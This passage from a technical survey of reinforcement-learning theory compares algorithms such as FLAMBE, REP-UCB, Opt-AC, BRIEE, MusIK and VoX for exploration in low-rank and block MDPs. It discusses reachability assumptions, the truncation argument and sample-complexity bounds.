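Solving the whole minimax objective requires a powerful oracle, so Modi and colleagues also give two alternatives. One, a greedy version, keeps a list of test functions. It fits features to all the functions on the list by least squares, then searches for a test function that these features fit badly and adds it to the list. With the list fixed, the random variation is the same for all features, so the least-squares step needs no correction. The search is still a saddle-point problem, which combines maximisation and minimisation. Modi and colleagues cite later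 experiments by other researchers as evidence that the greedy version is practical.

If Φ is small enough to enumerate, the agent can instead try every combination of three candidate features and find the worst test function for each by computing an eigenvector. This version needs no oracle, but its running time grows with the cube of the size of Φ.

The table gives the bounds on the number of episodes, without constants and logarithmic factors. The last column shows how much the denominator multiplies the bound when η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1:

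| Version of MOFFLE | What it must solve | Episodes | Factor from η and ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full objective | Min-max-min problem | d¹¹A¹⁴H⁷ / min(ε²η, η⁵) | 10¹⁰ |
| Greedy | Least squares and a saddle-point problem | d¹⁹A³²H¹⁹ / min(ε⁶η³, η¹¹) | 10²² |
| Enumeration | Eigenvectors for all combinations of features | d²⁵A⁵⁰H⁷ / min(ε²η, η¹⁷) | 10³⁴ |

For the full objective, ε²η is 10⁻⁴ and η⁵ is 10⁻¹⁰, and the smaller number determines the bound. The detailed theorem has a separate term for each stage. The exploration term contains 1/η⁵ and does not depend on ε, while the term for learning to maximise the reward contains only 1/(ε²η), or 10⁴. Most of the bound therefore comes from making sure that the agent covers the rarest latent variables.

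These rare cases may matter little for the reward. If the total reward of an episode is at most 1, a state that no policy reaches more than 1 percent of the time can add at most 0.01 to a policy's value, a tenth of the permitted error. Many such states together could matter, but the agent could ignore a few. The theorem does not allow this, because η must be a lower bound for every latent variable. If the robot's building has one corridor that no policy enters more than once in a million episodes, η is at most 10⁻⁶ and the factor rises from 10¹⁰ to 10³⁰, even if the corridor is empty.

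The earlier algorithms have the same weakness. HOMER's bound grows as 1/η³ and PCID's as 1/η⁷. For the robot with η = 0.01, the leading term of HOMER's bound, N⁸A⁴H/η³, is about 5 × 10²⁵ episodes, while OLIVE's bound is 3.2 × 10¹⁰. Modi and colleagues expect that better analysis could reduce MOFFLE's exponents, and Misra and colleagues did not try to optimise HOMER's. But a smaller exponent would not help if some state is almost impossible to reach.

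OLIVE learns from few episodes without assuming reachability. FLAMBE, which learns a full model of the transitions, also avoids the assumption if it can sample from that model, but it needs a function class for μ. The reward-free algorithm FRANCIS relies on a similar condition even with known linear features. Modi and colleagues left open the problem of finding a computationally efficient, model-free method that does not assume reachability. Mhammedi and colleagues later solved it with an algorithm called VoX.

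## Optimism inside a learned model since 2020

FLAMBE avoids the reachability assumption by learning the complete transition probabilities of a low-rank MDP, including μ, the part that describes the next state. With such a model, an agent can simulate the environment, find policies that lead somewhere unfamiliar, and then try them in the real environment. A model also makes local optimism computable again when the features are unknown. The agent learns features from its data, computes the elliptical bonus as if those features were correct, and plans inside the model with ordinary regression.

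### FLAMBE

*FLAMBE* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) gives the agent two function classes, one containing the true φ and one containing the true μ. The paper shows that low rank alone would not be enough. In its counterexample, the environment has rank 2 and M possible starting states, and the correct action in each is arbitrary, so the agent needs a number of episodes proportional to M.

FLAMBE ignores the reward and repeats the following steps:

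1. It runs its current exploration policy up to each time step, takes a random action, and records the transition (x,a,x′).
2. It fits a model to all the data by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the φ and μ that maximise Σ log⟨φ(x,a), μ(x′)⟩.
3. Inside the model, it plans with φᵀΛ⁻¹φ as the only reward and keeps updating Λ until no policy can earn much, as MOFFLE does with recorded data. A random mixture of these policies, followed by random actions, becomes the next exploration policy.

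The resulting model is accurate for every policy. At each time step, the predicted and true distributions of the next state differ by at most ε on average over the states the policy visits. A corridor that no policy enters more than once in a million episodes adds at most a millionth to this average, so the agent does not need to learn about it. The proof shows that each new exploration policy either reaches a new direction of the true features or confirms that the model is already accurate. The number of new directions is limited because the features have d dimensions.

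Step 3 uses no real episodes, but the agent must draw a next state x′ from the learned distribution. This can be difficult for a general function class, so Agarwal and colleagues assume a sampling oracle, which they suggest approximating with methods such as Langevin dynamics. They also describe a version that plans with real episodes. It needs no sampling oracle, but it again requires the reachability assumption, and its theorem covers only features that are probabilities of latent variables.

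FLAMBE's bound is H²²A⁹d⁷/ε¹⁰ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the robot with the camera, this is about 10⁵⁸ episodes at ε = 0.1. Here ε is the model's error at one step, and the loss in a policy's value can be H times as large. A variant with latent-variable features and a simpler planner lowers the bound for the robot to about 2 × 10³⁰. But in other low-rank MDPs, the number of latent variables can be exponential in a power of d.

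### REP-UCB

*Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs* (Uehara, Zhang and Sun, 2021) kept FLAMBE's function classes and likelihood oracle but replaced its separate exploration phase with optimism. The algorithm, REP-UCB, adds a bonus to the real reward, which is given in advance. The setting has no fixed horizon and discounts rewards by a factor γ at each step, so 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H. The transition probabilities are the same at every step.

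Each round has five steps:

1. The agent runs its latest policy and stops it at a random time, in some state x. It takes a random action a, which leads to x′, and then another random action a′, which leads to x″. It stores both transitions.
2. It fits φ̂ and μ̂ by maximum likelihood to all the transitions stored so far.
3. It recomputes the covariance matrix Λ̂ = λI + Σ φ̂φ̂ᵀ with the new features, using the pair (x,a) from every round.
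4. It sets the bonus to b(x,a) = min{α √(φ̂(x,a)ᵀΛ̂⁻¹φ̂(x,a)), 2}.
5. It computes the policy with the highest value in the learned model when the reward is r + b.

The learned model is a linear MDP with known features φ̂, so the agent can carry out step 5 by running an algorithm like LSVI-UCB on simulated transitions. As in FLAMBE, this requires sampling from the model. REP-UCB returns a policy drawn at random from all rounds. The algorithm has a sample complexity bound but no regret bound, because the agent ends every episode with random actions instead of following its policy.

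### Why the usual proof fails

In LSVI-UCB, the bonus exceeds the estimation error at every state and action. This does not hold in general when the feature map φ̂ is estimated. Suppose φ̂ assigns the same features to pictures of a familiar room and of an unexplored one. The bonus is then small in both rooms, even if the model is badly wrong about the unexplored one. Maximum likelihood guarantees accuracy on average over the training data, but not on every picture.

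The changing features also mean that the determinant argument from linear bandits, used to bound how often an agent can encounter large uncertainty, does not work here. That argument relies on tracking a single matrix as it grows, but REP-UCB's features can change completely between rounds, so a direction with plenty of data under the old features may have none under the new ones.

### Near-optimism at the start state

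The regret argument for optimism only requires the estimated value at the start of the episode to be high enough. Uehara and colleagues prove that REP-UCB nearly achieves this for every policy, even though its estimates may be too low in particular states.

For a policy π, let Vπ be its true value and V̂π its value in the learned model with the bonus included. Let f(x,a) be the sum over next states of |T̂(x′|x,a) − T(x′|x,a)|, where T̂ is the learned model. True values lie between 0 and 1, so using T̂ instead of T for one step changes the value by at most f. Following π through the learned model therefore gives, leaving out the discount factors,

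V̂π − Vπ ≥ average of Σ (b(xₕ,aₕ) − f(xₕ,aₕ)).

The sum is over time steps, and the average is over the paths that π takes in the learned model. It is enough to show that the bonuses outweigh the model errors in this average.

To do so, go back one step. In the learned model, the probability of each next state is linear in φ̂(x,a), so the average error at the next step is linear too:

average next error = ⟨φ̂(x,a), u⟩, with u = Σ μ̂(x′) · (average of f(x′,a′) over π's actions).

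By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

⟨φ̂, u⟩ ≤ √(φ̂ᵀΛ̂⁻¹φ̂) · √(uᵀΛ̂u).

The first factor is the bonus without α. The square of the other factor is λ|u|² plus the sum of ⟨φ̂(xᵢ,aᵢ), u⟩² over past rounds. Each term in that sum is the square of the average error one step after the recorded pair (xᵢ,aᵢ), with the average computed in the model. REP-UCB has real data about that next step because it stored a second transition in every round. The model is accurate on the first transitions, so the proof can replace simulated next states with real ones. It can also replace π's action with a random one, which introduces a factor of A. This leaves the squared error on the second transitions, which maximum likelihood keeps small.

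After n rounds, the average squared error on the training data is of order L/n, where L is the logarithm of n/δ times the number of candidate models, so the sum over past rounds is of order AL. The term λ|u|² adds about d²L, because λ is of order dL and |u|² is of order d. Setting α to order √((A + d²)L) therefore makes the bonus large enough.

The bonus for an action thus compensates for model errors one step later. Suppose that, in the learned model, a door leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. The model values the first room correctly but undervalues the second by 0.4. The average error is 0.2, so a bonus of 0.2 at the door corrects it, even if the bonus in the second room is close to zero. The agent's estimate is then not too low before it opens the door, though it is still too low once the agent is in the second room.

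Nothing comes before the first step of an episode, so no bonus covers the error there. This is why the value is only nearly optimistic. V̂π can fall below Vπ by an amount of order

√(AL / ((1 − γ)n)).

With four actions, an effective horizon of 20 steps and L = 100, this is about 0.09 after a million rounds, apart from constants.

### Progress in the true features

Near-optimism bounds the regret of a round by the bonuses and model errors along the policy's real path, plus the small shortfall. The proof then goes back one step again, this time in the real environment, where transition probabilities are linear in the true features φ⋆. The average bonus at the next step is at most about

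√(φ⋆ᵀΛ⋆⁻¹φ⋆) · √(A · Σ b²),

where Λ⋆ is the covariance matrix of the true features under all past policies and Σ b² is the sum of squared bonuses over the recorded pairs. This sum is at most α²d for any learned features, because the sum of φ̂ᵀΛ̂⁻¹φ̂ over the data that make up Λ̂ never exceeds d. The true features never change, so the determinant argument applies to Λ⋆ and bounds the total of the first factor over N rounds by about √(dN). The agent never computes Λ⋆, which appears only in the proof.

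Multiplying these terms gives a total regret of order d√(A(A + d²)N), apart from logarithms and powers of the horizon. Uehara and colleagues simplify A + d² to Ad² and obtain a sample complexity of

d⁴A² log(|M|/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)⁵),

where |M| is the number of candidate models.

### RAFFLE and the optimistic actor-critic

*Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2023) improved the dependence of sample complexity on the horizon. Its algorithm, RAFFLE, uses the bonus as its only reward and stops when no policy can collect much of it in the learned model. The model is then accurate for every policy, so the agent can plan for any reward without new data.

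RAFFLE also caps every estimated value at 1, the most any policy can earn, which prevents inflated values from magnifying errors in the transition probabilities. In REP-UCB, bonuses can raise an estimated value to about 2/(1 − γ), and a small error in the transition probabilities then has an effect up to 2/(1 − γ) times as large.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Computational Barrier*, changed how the agent plans. Their algorithm, Opt-AC, is an actor-critic method, which maintains a policy (the actor) and an estimate of its values (the critic). It fits a model and computes a bonus much as REP-UCB does. It then builds its policy from the last step to the first, as PSDP does, but uses simulated episodes instead of real ones. Opt-AC caps each estimated value at the number of remaining steps.

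The policies for later steps are already fixed, so the agent only has to evaluate them. Huang and colleagues rank policy evaluation as the easiest of the standard planning tasks, judging by the best known methods. With 20 steps, each new policy takes at most 190 least-squares regressions.

Opt-AC's analysis also saves a factor of d. REP-UCB's proof compares Λ̂ with its expected value, using a penalty λ of order d, and this penalty produces the d² in α². Huang and colleagues work with Λ̂ directly and set λ to 1/d, so a smaller bonus is enough.

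Comparing the bounds requires a common reward scale. REP-UCB and RAFFLE assume a total reward of at most 1 per episode, while Opt-AC allows a reward of up to 1 at every step. Dividing such rewards by H brings them to the smaller scale, but it also divides the permitted error by H, which adds a factor of H² to the bound. The table makes this adjustment. The last column allows a loss of one tenth of the largest possible reward, without constants, logarithms and class sizes:

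| Algorithm | Published bound | With rewards up to 1 per step | Episodes for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| REP-UCB | d⁴A² / (ε²(1 − γ)⁵) | H⁷d⁴A² / ε² | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| RAFFLE | H³d²A(d² + A) / ε² | H⁵d²A(d² + A) / ε² | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Opt-AC | H⁵d³A² / ε² | H⁵d³A² / ε² | 1 × 10¹³ |

FLAMBE does not fit into the table because its ε measures model error. The REP-UCB entry is approximate because it replaces 1/(1 − γ) with H. REP-UCB also learns one set of transition probabilities for all time steps, while the other two algorithms learn a separate set for each step, so the substitution is not exact.

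All of these are larger than the bound for OLIVE, which is not computationally efficient. Cheng and colleagues also prove that any algorithm for low-rank MDPs needs at least on the order of HdA/ε² episodes when the total reward is at most 1. This is about 800,000 episodes for the robot at ε = 0.1. The factor A does not appear in bounds for linear MDPs, where the agent can predict the results of all actions after trying at most d with independent features. When the features are unknown, the agent has to try each action.

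Opt-AC also needs a suitable distribution over states and actions from which to start its simulated episodes. This distribution must cover, to within a factor C, the states that the best policy reaches in each learned model. A larger C doesn't affect the number of real episodes, but it requires more accurate regressions. Huang and colleagues suggest a uniform distribution when the state space is bounded. That may work for a few joint angles, but C would be extremely large for the robot with the camera, because almost every image drawn uniformly at random is noise.

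### Experiments on simulated robots

Control tasks are rarely exactly low-rank. Huang and colleagues prove that many smooth transition distributions are within ζ of a low-rank form with about 1/ζ² features. At ζ = 0.01, the number of features d is roughly 10,000, so d³ is roughly 10¹². They have not yet extended Opt-AC's guarantee to such approximations.

They tested a practical variant on six tasks from Gym, a standard collection of simulated environments. The baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method that explores by keeping its policy random. The variant trains a network to predict the next state and uses its last hidden layer as features for the critic, with or without a bonus. The table shows the final score, averaged over four runs, with the standard deviation. Higher is better:

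| Task | SAC | Learned features | Learned features and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2081 ± 465 | 2701 ± 663 | 1910 ± 422 |
| HalfCheetah | 4994 ± 99 | 6152 ± 657 | 6454 ± 479 |
| Hopper | 1316 ± 740 | 1449 ± 598 | 1431 ± 538 |
| Reacher | −4.81 ± 0.19 | −5.75 ± 0.85 | −3.86 ± 0.18 |
| Pendulum | 156 ± 3 | 153 ± 4 | 153 ± 3 |
| InvertedPendulum | −0.0028 | −0.0028 | −0.0029 |

The learned features clearly helped on HalfCheetah, but the evidence for the bonus is weaker. The bonus improved the result on Reacher. Huang and colleagues also name Ant as a task where it helps, but the average there fell from 2701 to 1910 with the bonus, below SAC's. Its other effects were small compared with the variation between runs. The programs also update the policy by SAC's rule instead of working backwards through the episode, so the experiments do not test the algorithm in the theorem.

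### Fewer fits and fewer plans

REP-UCB fits a new model and plans again after every episode. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* (Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi, 2026) reduces how often the agent must do each in tabular and linear MDPs. Its algorithm divides the T episodes into epochs of increasing length, and each epoch into H segments. The agent plans once at the start of each segment, draws its policies from the same mixture throughout the segment, and fits a model once at the end.

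If the agent knows T in advance, it needs only about log log T epochs. With 20 million episodes of 20 steps, the tabular schedule has four epochs and therefore 80 calls to each oracle. If T is unknown, the number of epochs grows like log T. In both cases the number of calls does not depend on the number of states and actions.

The method explores without optimism. In the tabular case, each plan maximises

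V̂(p) + (1/η) Σ log(d(x,a) + β),

where V̂(p) is the estimated value of a mixture of policies p, d(x,a) is the estimated probability of visiting a state and action at the current step, and η and β are constants for the epoch. The estimate d leaves out very rare transitions. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so the agent avoids neglecting any state and action that it can reach. For linear MDPs, the logarithm of a determinant of the feature covariance matrix replaces the sum.

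Regret grows like √T in tabular problems and T^(3/4) in linear MDPs, up to logarithmic factors. However, the constants are so large that with 100 visible states, four actions and 20 steps, the tabular bound is no better than the trivial one until the agent has run more than 10⁴⁷ episodes. The linear version also requires known features, so it does not replace REP-UCB in low-rank MDPs.

### Modelling the pictures

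The efficiency of FLAMBE, REP-UCB, RAFFLE and Opt-AC depends on having a class of functions that contains the true μ. Krishnamurthy points out that assuming this is stronger than assuming a class for φ alone. In a block MDP, μ gives the probability that each hidden state produces a given picture. The robot could choose good actions without knowing these probabilities, but to learn the full model it must describe the light, shadows and sensor noise in every room.

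The likelihood is also hard to compute. Each candidate model must assign probabilities that add up to 1 over all possible pictures, and the theorems assume that it does. According to Krishnamurthy, practical agents with a similar design usually train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate observations from a short random code, and sometimes compute their bonus with an ensemble. The proof of near-optimism does not cover the autoencoder or the ensemble.

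Maximum likelihood can also select a poor model when the class describes the pictures only roughly. The previous picture and action reveal at most which of 100 hidden states comes next, so using them can raise the average log-likelihood of the next picture by at most ln 100, or about 4.6. A picture has 4,096 pixels, so a slightly better description of the lighting that gains 0.01 per pixel raises the log-likelihood by about 41. If no model in the class is right about both the lighting and the robot's movements, maximum likelihood can select one that predicts the lighting well and the movements badly.

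## Removing the reachability assumption, 2022 to 2025

REP-UCB and Opt-AC do not need every state to be easy to reach, but they have to model the agent's observations. HOMER and MOFFLE do not have to model observations, but their guarantees become useless if even one state is almost impossible to reach. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers found algorithms with neither problem. Most of the proofs use the same argument, comparing the agent with policies in an imaginary environment that lacks the hard-to-reach states.

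### The truncation argument

Hard-to-reach states contribute little reward, but errors at missed states can grow from one step to the next. The truncation argument prevents this by changing the proof's benchmark for the agent's policies. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) gives a clear version for block MDPs.

Let M be a block MDP with S hidden states at each of H steps and a total reward between 0 and 1, and let σ be a small threshold. The imaginary environment M̄ starts as a copy of M and is modified one step at a time, beginning with the first. If every policy reaches a hidden state with probability less than σ, given the changes made at earlier steps, all transitions into that state lead instead to a terminal state, where the agent stays without further reward until the episode ends.

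For each hidden state in M̄, either some policy reaches it with probability at least σ or no policy reaches it. Redirecting transitions away from one state does not affect the chance of reaching the others at the same step, and changes at later steps do not affect earlier ones. M̄ therefore satisfies the condition that the reachability assumption places on M, except at states that no policy reaches.

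For every policy π, the values in the two environments satisfy

Vπ − HSσ ≤ V̄π ≤ Vπ.

The right-hand inequality holds because rewards are non-negative and a redirected episode earns zero reward from then on, so redirection cannot increase any policy's value. For the left-hand inequality, M̄ redirects at most S states per step, each reached with probability below σ. An episode is then redirected with probability at most HSσ, and redirection lowers its total reward by at most 1.

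The agent never constructs M̄ and doesn't know which states it lacks. It runs the usual algorithm in the real environment, building a policy cover step by step and using PSDP to find a policy π̂ for each target state. The proof compares the real value of π̂ with the best value in M̄:

V(π̂) ≥ max V̄π − e.

The error e comes only from states that the best policy for M̄ visits in M̄, and the cover provides data from all of them. In the real environment, π̂ may pass through a missed state and act badly there, but it still collects at least zero reward, which is what the benchmark gets.

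Let the reward be 1 for reaching a hidden state s, and let p be the highest probability of reaching s in M̄. If p is not zero, it is at least σ. With enough data, e is at most σ/2, so π̂ really reaches s with probability at least p − σ/2, which is at least p/2. The cover for the next step is therefore as good, relative to M̄, as the covers for earlier steps. The proof returns from M̄ to M only once, at the end, which adds an error of at most HSσ.

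### Three rooms

Suppose the agent chooses between two actions at the start, which lead to three rooms with these probabilities:

| Action | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.700 | 0.296 | 0.004 |
| Right | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0 |

Let σ = 0.01 and e = 0.005. No policy reaches C with probability above 0.004, so M̄ sends the agent to the terminal state instead of C. PSDP finds policies that reach A with probability at least 0.695 and B with probability at least 0.795, but it may never find C.

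The next step has a room D. With the right actions, the agent reaches D half the time from A, always from C, and never from B. The best policy goes left and reaches D with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.004 = 0.354. In M̄ this probability is 0.350. An agent without data from C may take the wrong action there, but it still reaches D with probability at least 0.345.

The shortfall is 0.005 relative to M̄, the same as for A and B, and 0.009 relative to M, which includes the 0.004 lost in C. A proof that used M as its benchmark throughout would carry the larger error to the next step, where it could grow again. Using M̄ instead lets the proof count the loss from C only at the end.

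The argument fails if rewards can be negative. Suppose C gives a reward of −1 and the other rooms give nothing. Going left is then worth −0.004 in M but 0 in M̄, so a real policy can fall short of the benchmark by passing through a missed room. With many missed rooms, this gap could approach HSσ, while the induction allows an error of only σ/2. For the robot with the camera, which has 100 hidden states and 20 steps, HSσ is 2,000σ.

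If truncation may reduce the robot's value by up to 0.1, σ can be 0.1/2,000 = 0.00005. The benchmark then excludes a corridor that no policy enters more than once in a million episodes, which reduces the value by at most a millionth. The threshold σ replaces η in the proof, but it depends on the permitted loss and the size of the problem, not on the rarest state in the environment.

### BRIEE

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022) introduced BRIEE, the first efficient model-free algorithm for block MDPs that does not assume reachability. BRIEE uses optimism instead of truncation, and combines MOFFLE's minimax objective with REP-UCB's near-optimism.

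In each round, the agent collects transitions at every time step with its latest policy and some random actions. It then learns a decoder ψ̂ from all the data and adds the bonus

b(x,a) = min{α/√(λ + N(ψ̂(x),a)), 2},

where N counts how often the agent has taken action a in pictures that the decoder assigns to the same state as x. This is the count-based bonus of UCBVI with learned states in place of known ones. When the decoder changes, the agent recomputes the counts from its stored pictures. It plans by least-squares regression on the recorded data, with the bonus added to the reward.

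The proof of near-optimism for REP-UCB uses a learned model of the environment. BRIEE doesn't learn one, but its regressions give the same result as planning in a model built directly from the data. This model draws the next picture after a learned state and action from the recorded pictures that followed them, in proportion to how often each occurred. The resulting probabilities are never negative, but the same construction can give negative numbers in a general low-rank MDP. Zhang and colleagues identify this as perhaps the only part of their analysis that does not extend beyond block MDPs.

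BRIEE needs on the order of S⁸A¹⁴H⁹ log|Φ|/ε⁴ episodes, where Φ is the class of candidate features. The dependence on ε is worse than the usual 1/ε² because the bound on the learned features' mean squared error falls only as 1/√n with n samples, so the error itself falls as n^(−1/4). Halving the error takes 16 times as many episodes instead of four.

Zhang and colleagues tested BRIEE on the diabolical combination lock that Misra and colleagues had used for HOMER. Both algorithms solved locks of up to 100 steps, but BRIEE needed fewer episodes. BRIEE also solved a variant without block structure, which its theorem doesn't cover. When the environment gave frequent, helpful rewards, BRIEE could learn from them while exploring, whereas HOMER had to finish building its policy cover first.

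### MusIK

*Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) showed that an algorithm could also avoid the reachability assumption without optimism. It had been unknown whether any method that builds policy covers step by step could do this. The paper's algorithm, MusIK, achieves the optimal dependence on ε and only has to solve an ordinary prediction problem instead of optimizing a minimax objective.

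To build the cover for step h, MusIK works backwards from step h − 1. At each earlier step t, it already has S partial policies that lead from step t + 1 to step h. It then does the following:

1. The agent follows a random policy from the cover for step t, takes a random action a, and follows a randomly chosen partial policy, number j, to step h.
2. A classifier learns to predict both a and j from the pictures at steps t and h. It sees the pictures only through a decoder, which it learns at the same time.
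3. For each learned state i at step h, the new partial policy looks at the current picture, takes the action a that the classifier considers most likely given an arrival in i, and continues with the corresponding partial policy j.

The classifier can guide the agent because the agent chose a and j uniformly at random. By Bayes' rule, the choice that most probably preceded an arrival in i is also the choice most likely to lead there. Suppose that, with the same continuation, one action reaches a room with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.2. The first action then accounts for 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 percent, of the arrivals. MusIK can therefore find policies for reaching hidden states without defining a reward for reaching them.

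A decoder that predicts an action from two consecutive pictures can merge states that the agent must distinguish, as happened with s₇ and s₈ in the eight-state example. Using pictures further apart removes this problem. The agent reaches s₇ from s₁ only if its first action was 1, and s₈ only if it was 2, so a decoder that merged them could not predict the first action.

The proof uses a form of truncation in which the imaginary environment has an extra action that ends the episode. The benchmark policies must take this action in every hard-to-reach state. MusIK needs on the order of

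A²S¹⁰H⁴(AS³ + log|Φ|)/ε²

episodes to cover every hidden state that some policy reaches with probability at least ε. For each such state, the cover contains a policy that reaches it at least a quarter as often as the best policy does.

A cover used in PSDP needs a threshold much smaller than the permitted loss in value. If rewards are at most 1 per step and the permitted loss is ε, the threshold is ε/(2SH²). If the robot may lose a tenth of the largest possible reward, the bound is about 10⁴² episodes for MusIK and about 10⁴⁰ for BRIEE, ignoring constants, logarithms and class sizes. MusIK's bound grows more slowly as ε shrinks, but it is smaller than BRIEE's only when the permitted loss is below about 1 percent. Mhammedi and colleagues describe their bound's dependence on S, A and H as loose, and MusIK performed as well as or better than HOMER and BRIEE in a small experiment.

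### Sparse linear MDPs

BRIEE and MusIK both assume an oracle for learning the decoder. *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2023) used truncation in a setting where the whole algorithm runs in polynomial time. The agent knows a long list of d features but doesn't know which k of them determine the transitions and rewards. An engineer might create such a list by including every measurement that could matter.

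The POEM algorithm needs a number of episodes polynomial in k, A, H, 1/ε and log d, and its running time is polynomial in d. With a million candidate features, log d is about 14, whereas the number of episodes LSVI-UCB needs grows with d³. Earlier methods for this problem assumed that a known policy, or every policy, already produced varied data, which largely removes the need to explore.

POEM constructs what Golowich and colleagues call an emulator, a small set of estimated transitions that are non-negative and accurate enough to compute certain Bellman backups. A convex program finds the emulator, and a greedy procedure uses it to pick policies one at a time, each reaching as many uncovered states as possible. Repeatedly estimating the features and exploring with them would not work here, because exploration needs few episodes only if the estimated features are also sparse, and finding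 a sparse solution to a regression problem is probably intractable.

The emulator is only approximate, so a single fixed truncation is not enough. Golowich and colleagues use a sequence of truncated environments that change as the agent makes progress. Their result also applies to block MDPs whose decoder is a shallow decision tree. For these MDPs, the number of episodes is polynomial in the size of the tree, and the running time is quasi-polynomial, or slightly more than polynomial.

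### Barycentric spanners

General low-rank MDPs are harder because they may have no hidden states to target one at a time. Mhammedi and colleagues' algorithm, VoX (Volumetric Exploration), instead looks for d policies whose average features can represent those of every other policy.

Let w(π) be the average of φ(x,a) at step h under policy π. A barycentric spanner is a set of d policies π₁, …, π_d such that, for every policy π,

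w(π) = β₁w(π₁) + … + β_d w(π_d), with every βᵢ between −C and C.

In a low-rank MDP, policy π reaches state x at the next step with probability ⟨w(π), μ(x)⟩. This probability is therefore the same weighted sum of the probabilities for π₁, …, π_d. Since no weight exceeds C, one of these d policies reaches x with at least 1/(dC) times the probability under any other policy, or 1/20 when d = 10 and C = 2. So a spanner is a policy cover, even with infinitely many states.

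The agent can find a spanner by increasing a determinant, which measures the volume spanned by the d vectors. Suppose d = 2 and the current policies have average features (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5). The determinant of these nearly parallel vectors is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. Another policy has average features (0.1, 0.9), which equal −4 times the first vector plus 5 times the second. Replacing the second vector with the new one raises the determinant to 0.5, and the discarded vector equals 0.8 times the first plus 0.2 times the new one.

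By Cramer's rule, replacing w(πᵢ) with w(π) multiplies the determinant by βᵢ. The agent therefore keeps replacing vectors until no replacement would more than double the determinant's absolute value, which ensures that all the weights are between −2 and 2.

The algorithm can find a replacement without listing all the policies. When the other vectors are fixed, the determinant is a linear function ⟨θ, w(π)⟩ of the new vector w(π). To find the best replacement, the algorithm searches for one policy that maximises the reward ⟨θ, φ(x,a)⟩ at step h and another that maximises its negative. PSDP can solve both problems using the covers for earlier steps. The whole computation takes on the order of d log(d/ε) such searches.

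Awerbuch and Kleinberg introduced this method for exact optimisation. VoX needs a version that tolerates errors, because PSDP is approximate and the agent has to estimate w(π) by averaging over real episodes. The new version moves each vector it finds slightly further in the direction θ, so that estimation errors do not dominate in directions where the policies barely differ.

### Learned features in VoX

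VoX has to learn the features before it can compute a spanner. At each step h, the agent runs a random policy from the current cover, takes a random action, and fits features φ̂ with MOFFLE's minimax objective. The test functions have a simpler form than MOFFLE's:

v(x′) = max ⟨θ, φ(x′,a′)⟩,

where the maximum is over actions a′, φ is a candidate feature map and θ has length at most 1.

For each state, these test functions include, up to scaling, the highest probability of reaching that state one step after x′. Features that fit their averages therefore contain information about which states the agent can reach two steps later. VoX computes a spanner for φ̂ at step h, adds a random action at step h + 1, and uses the resulting d policies as the cover for step h + 2.

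The learned features are accurate only on average over the training data. MOFFLE and BRIEE explore with elliptical bonuses, and their proofs need latent-variable or block structure to handle such features. VoX uses a spanner and needs neither kind of structure. Mhammedi and colleagues suggest that this is because a spanner depends only on the average of φ̂, while an elliptical bonus depends on averages of products of its entries. They leave a full explanation to future work.

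The guarantee for VoX also required a better analysis of the minimax objective. In earlier proofs, the bound on the regression weights grew as the desired error shrank, which would have made the guarantee vacuous. The new analysis bounds the weights by a polynomial in d.

### From signed to non-negative rewards

The search for a spanner conflicts with the truncation argument because the reward ⟨θ, φ̂(x,a)⟩ can be negative. The first version of the algorithm, SpanRL (NeurIPS 2023), therefore still needed a reachability assumption, though a weaker one than MOFFLE's.

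A later revision removed the assumption. It replaced the spanner with a generalised optimal design, a weighted set of policies computed by the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, and its sample complexity was polynomial but larger. The current version returns to spanners and changes the vectors that they have to represent. It replaces w(π) with

w(π,θ) = average of φ̂(x,a) · 1{⟨θ, φ̂(x,a)⟩ ≥ 0},

which leaves out any state and action whose features have a negative inner product with θ. Maximising ⟨θ, w(π,θ)⟩ is then the same as maximising the reward

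max(0, ⟨θ, φ̂(x,a)⟩),

which is never negative. For example, with θ = (1, −1), the features (0.8, 0.2) earn 0.6 in both versions. The features (0.3, 0.7) used to earn −0.4 and now earn 0.

To see why the smaller averages still give a cover, suppose for now that the features are the true ones. The inner product of φ(x,a) and μ(x′) is a probability, so it is never negative. If θ points along μ(x′), the new rule leaves out nothing that contributes to reaching x′. For any other θ, the rule can only lower the probability attributed to a policy in the spanner, so the policy's real chance of reaching x′ is at least that high. The earlier argument therefore still applies.

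Truncation must also change when there are infinitely many states, because each state may have negligible probability. VoX divides the probability of reaching x by the length of μ(x), and the proof excludes states for which this ratio is below η = ε/(4Hd^(3/2)) under every policy. At each step, any benchmark policy reaches the excluded states with total probability at most ηd^(3/2). This bound replaces Sσ in the argument for block MDPs.

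### What VoX settled

VoX needs on the order of

d¹³A²H⁶(d + log|Φ|)/ε²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. In the resulting cover, some policy reaches each state at least 1/(8Ad) as often as any policy could, except for states whose probability relative to the length of μ(x) is below ε under every policy. The agent can then use PSDP to find a good policy for any reward.

With d = 10, the factor d¹³ alone is ten trillion. For four actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 10²⁵ episodes, even without constants, logarithms and the size of the feature class. Running that many would take about 300 billion years at a million episodes per second. Doubling d multiplies the bound by at least 8,192. For the robot, with d = 100, the bound is about 10³⁹ episodes. These are worst-case upper bounds, and VoX might need far fewer episodes in practice, but Mhammedi and colleagues did not run experiments.

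In 2021, Modi and colleagues left open the problem of finding an efficient, model-free algorithm that doesn't assume reachability. VoX is such an algorithm, provided it has a solver for the minimax objective. One sentence in the current version of the VoX paper still lists removing reachability as future work, but it appears to be left over from the first version, since the theorem doesn't use the assumption.

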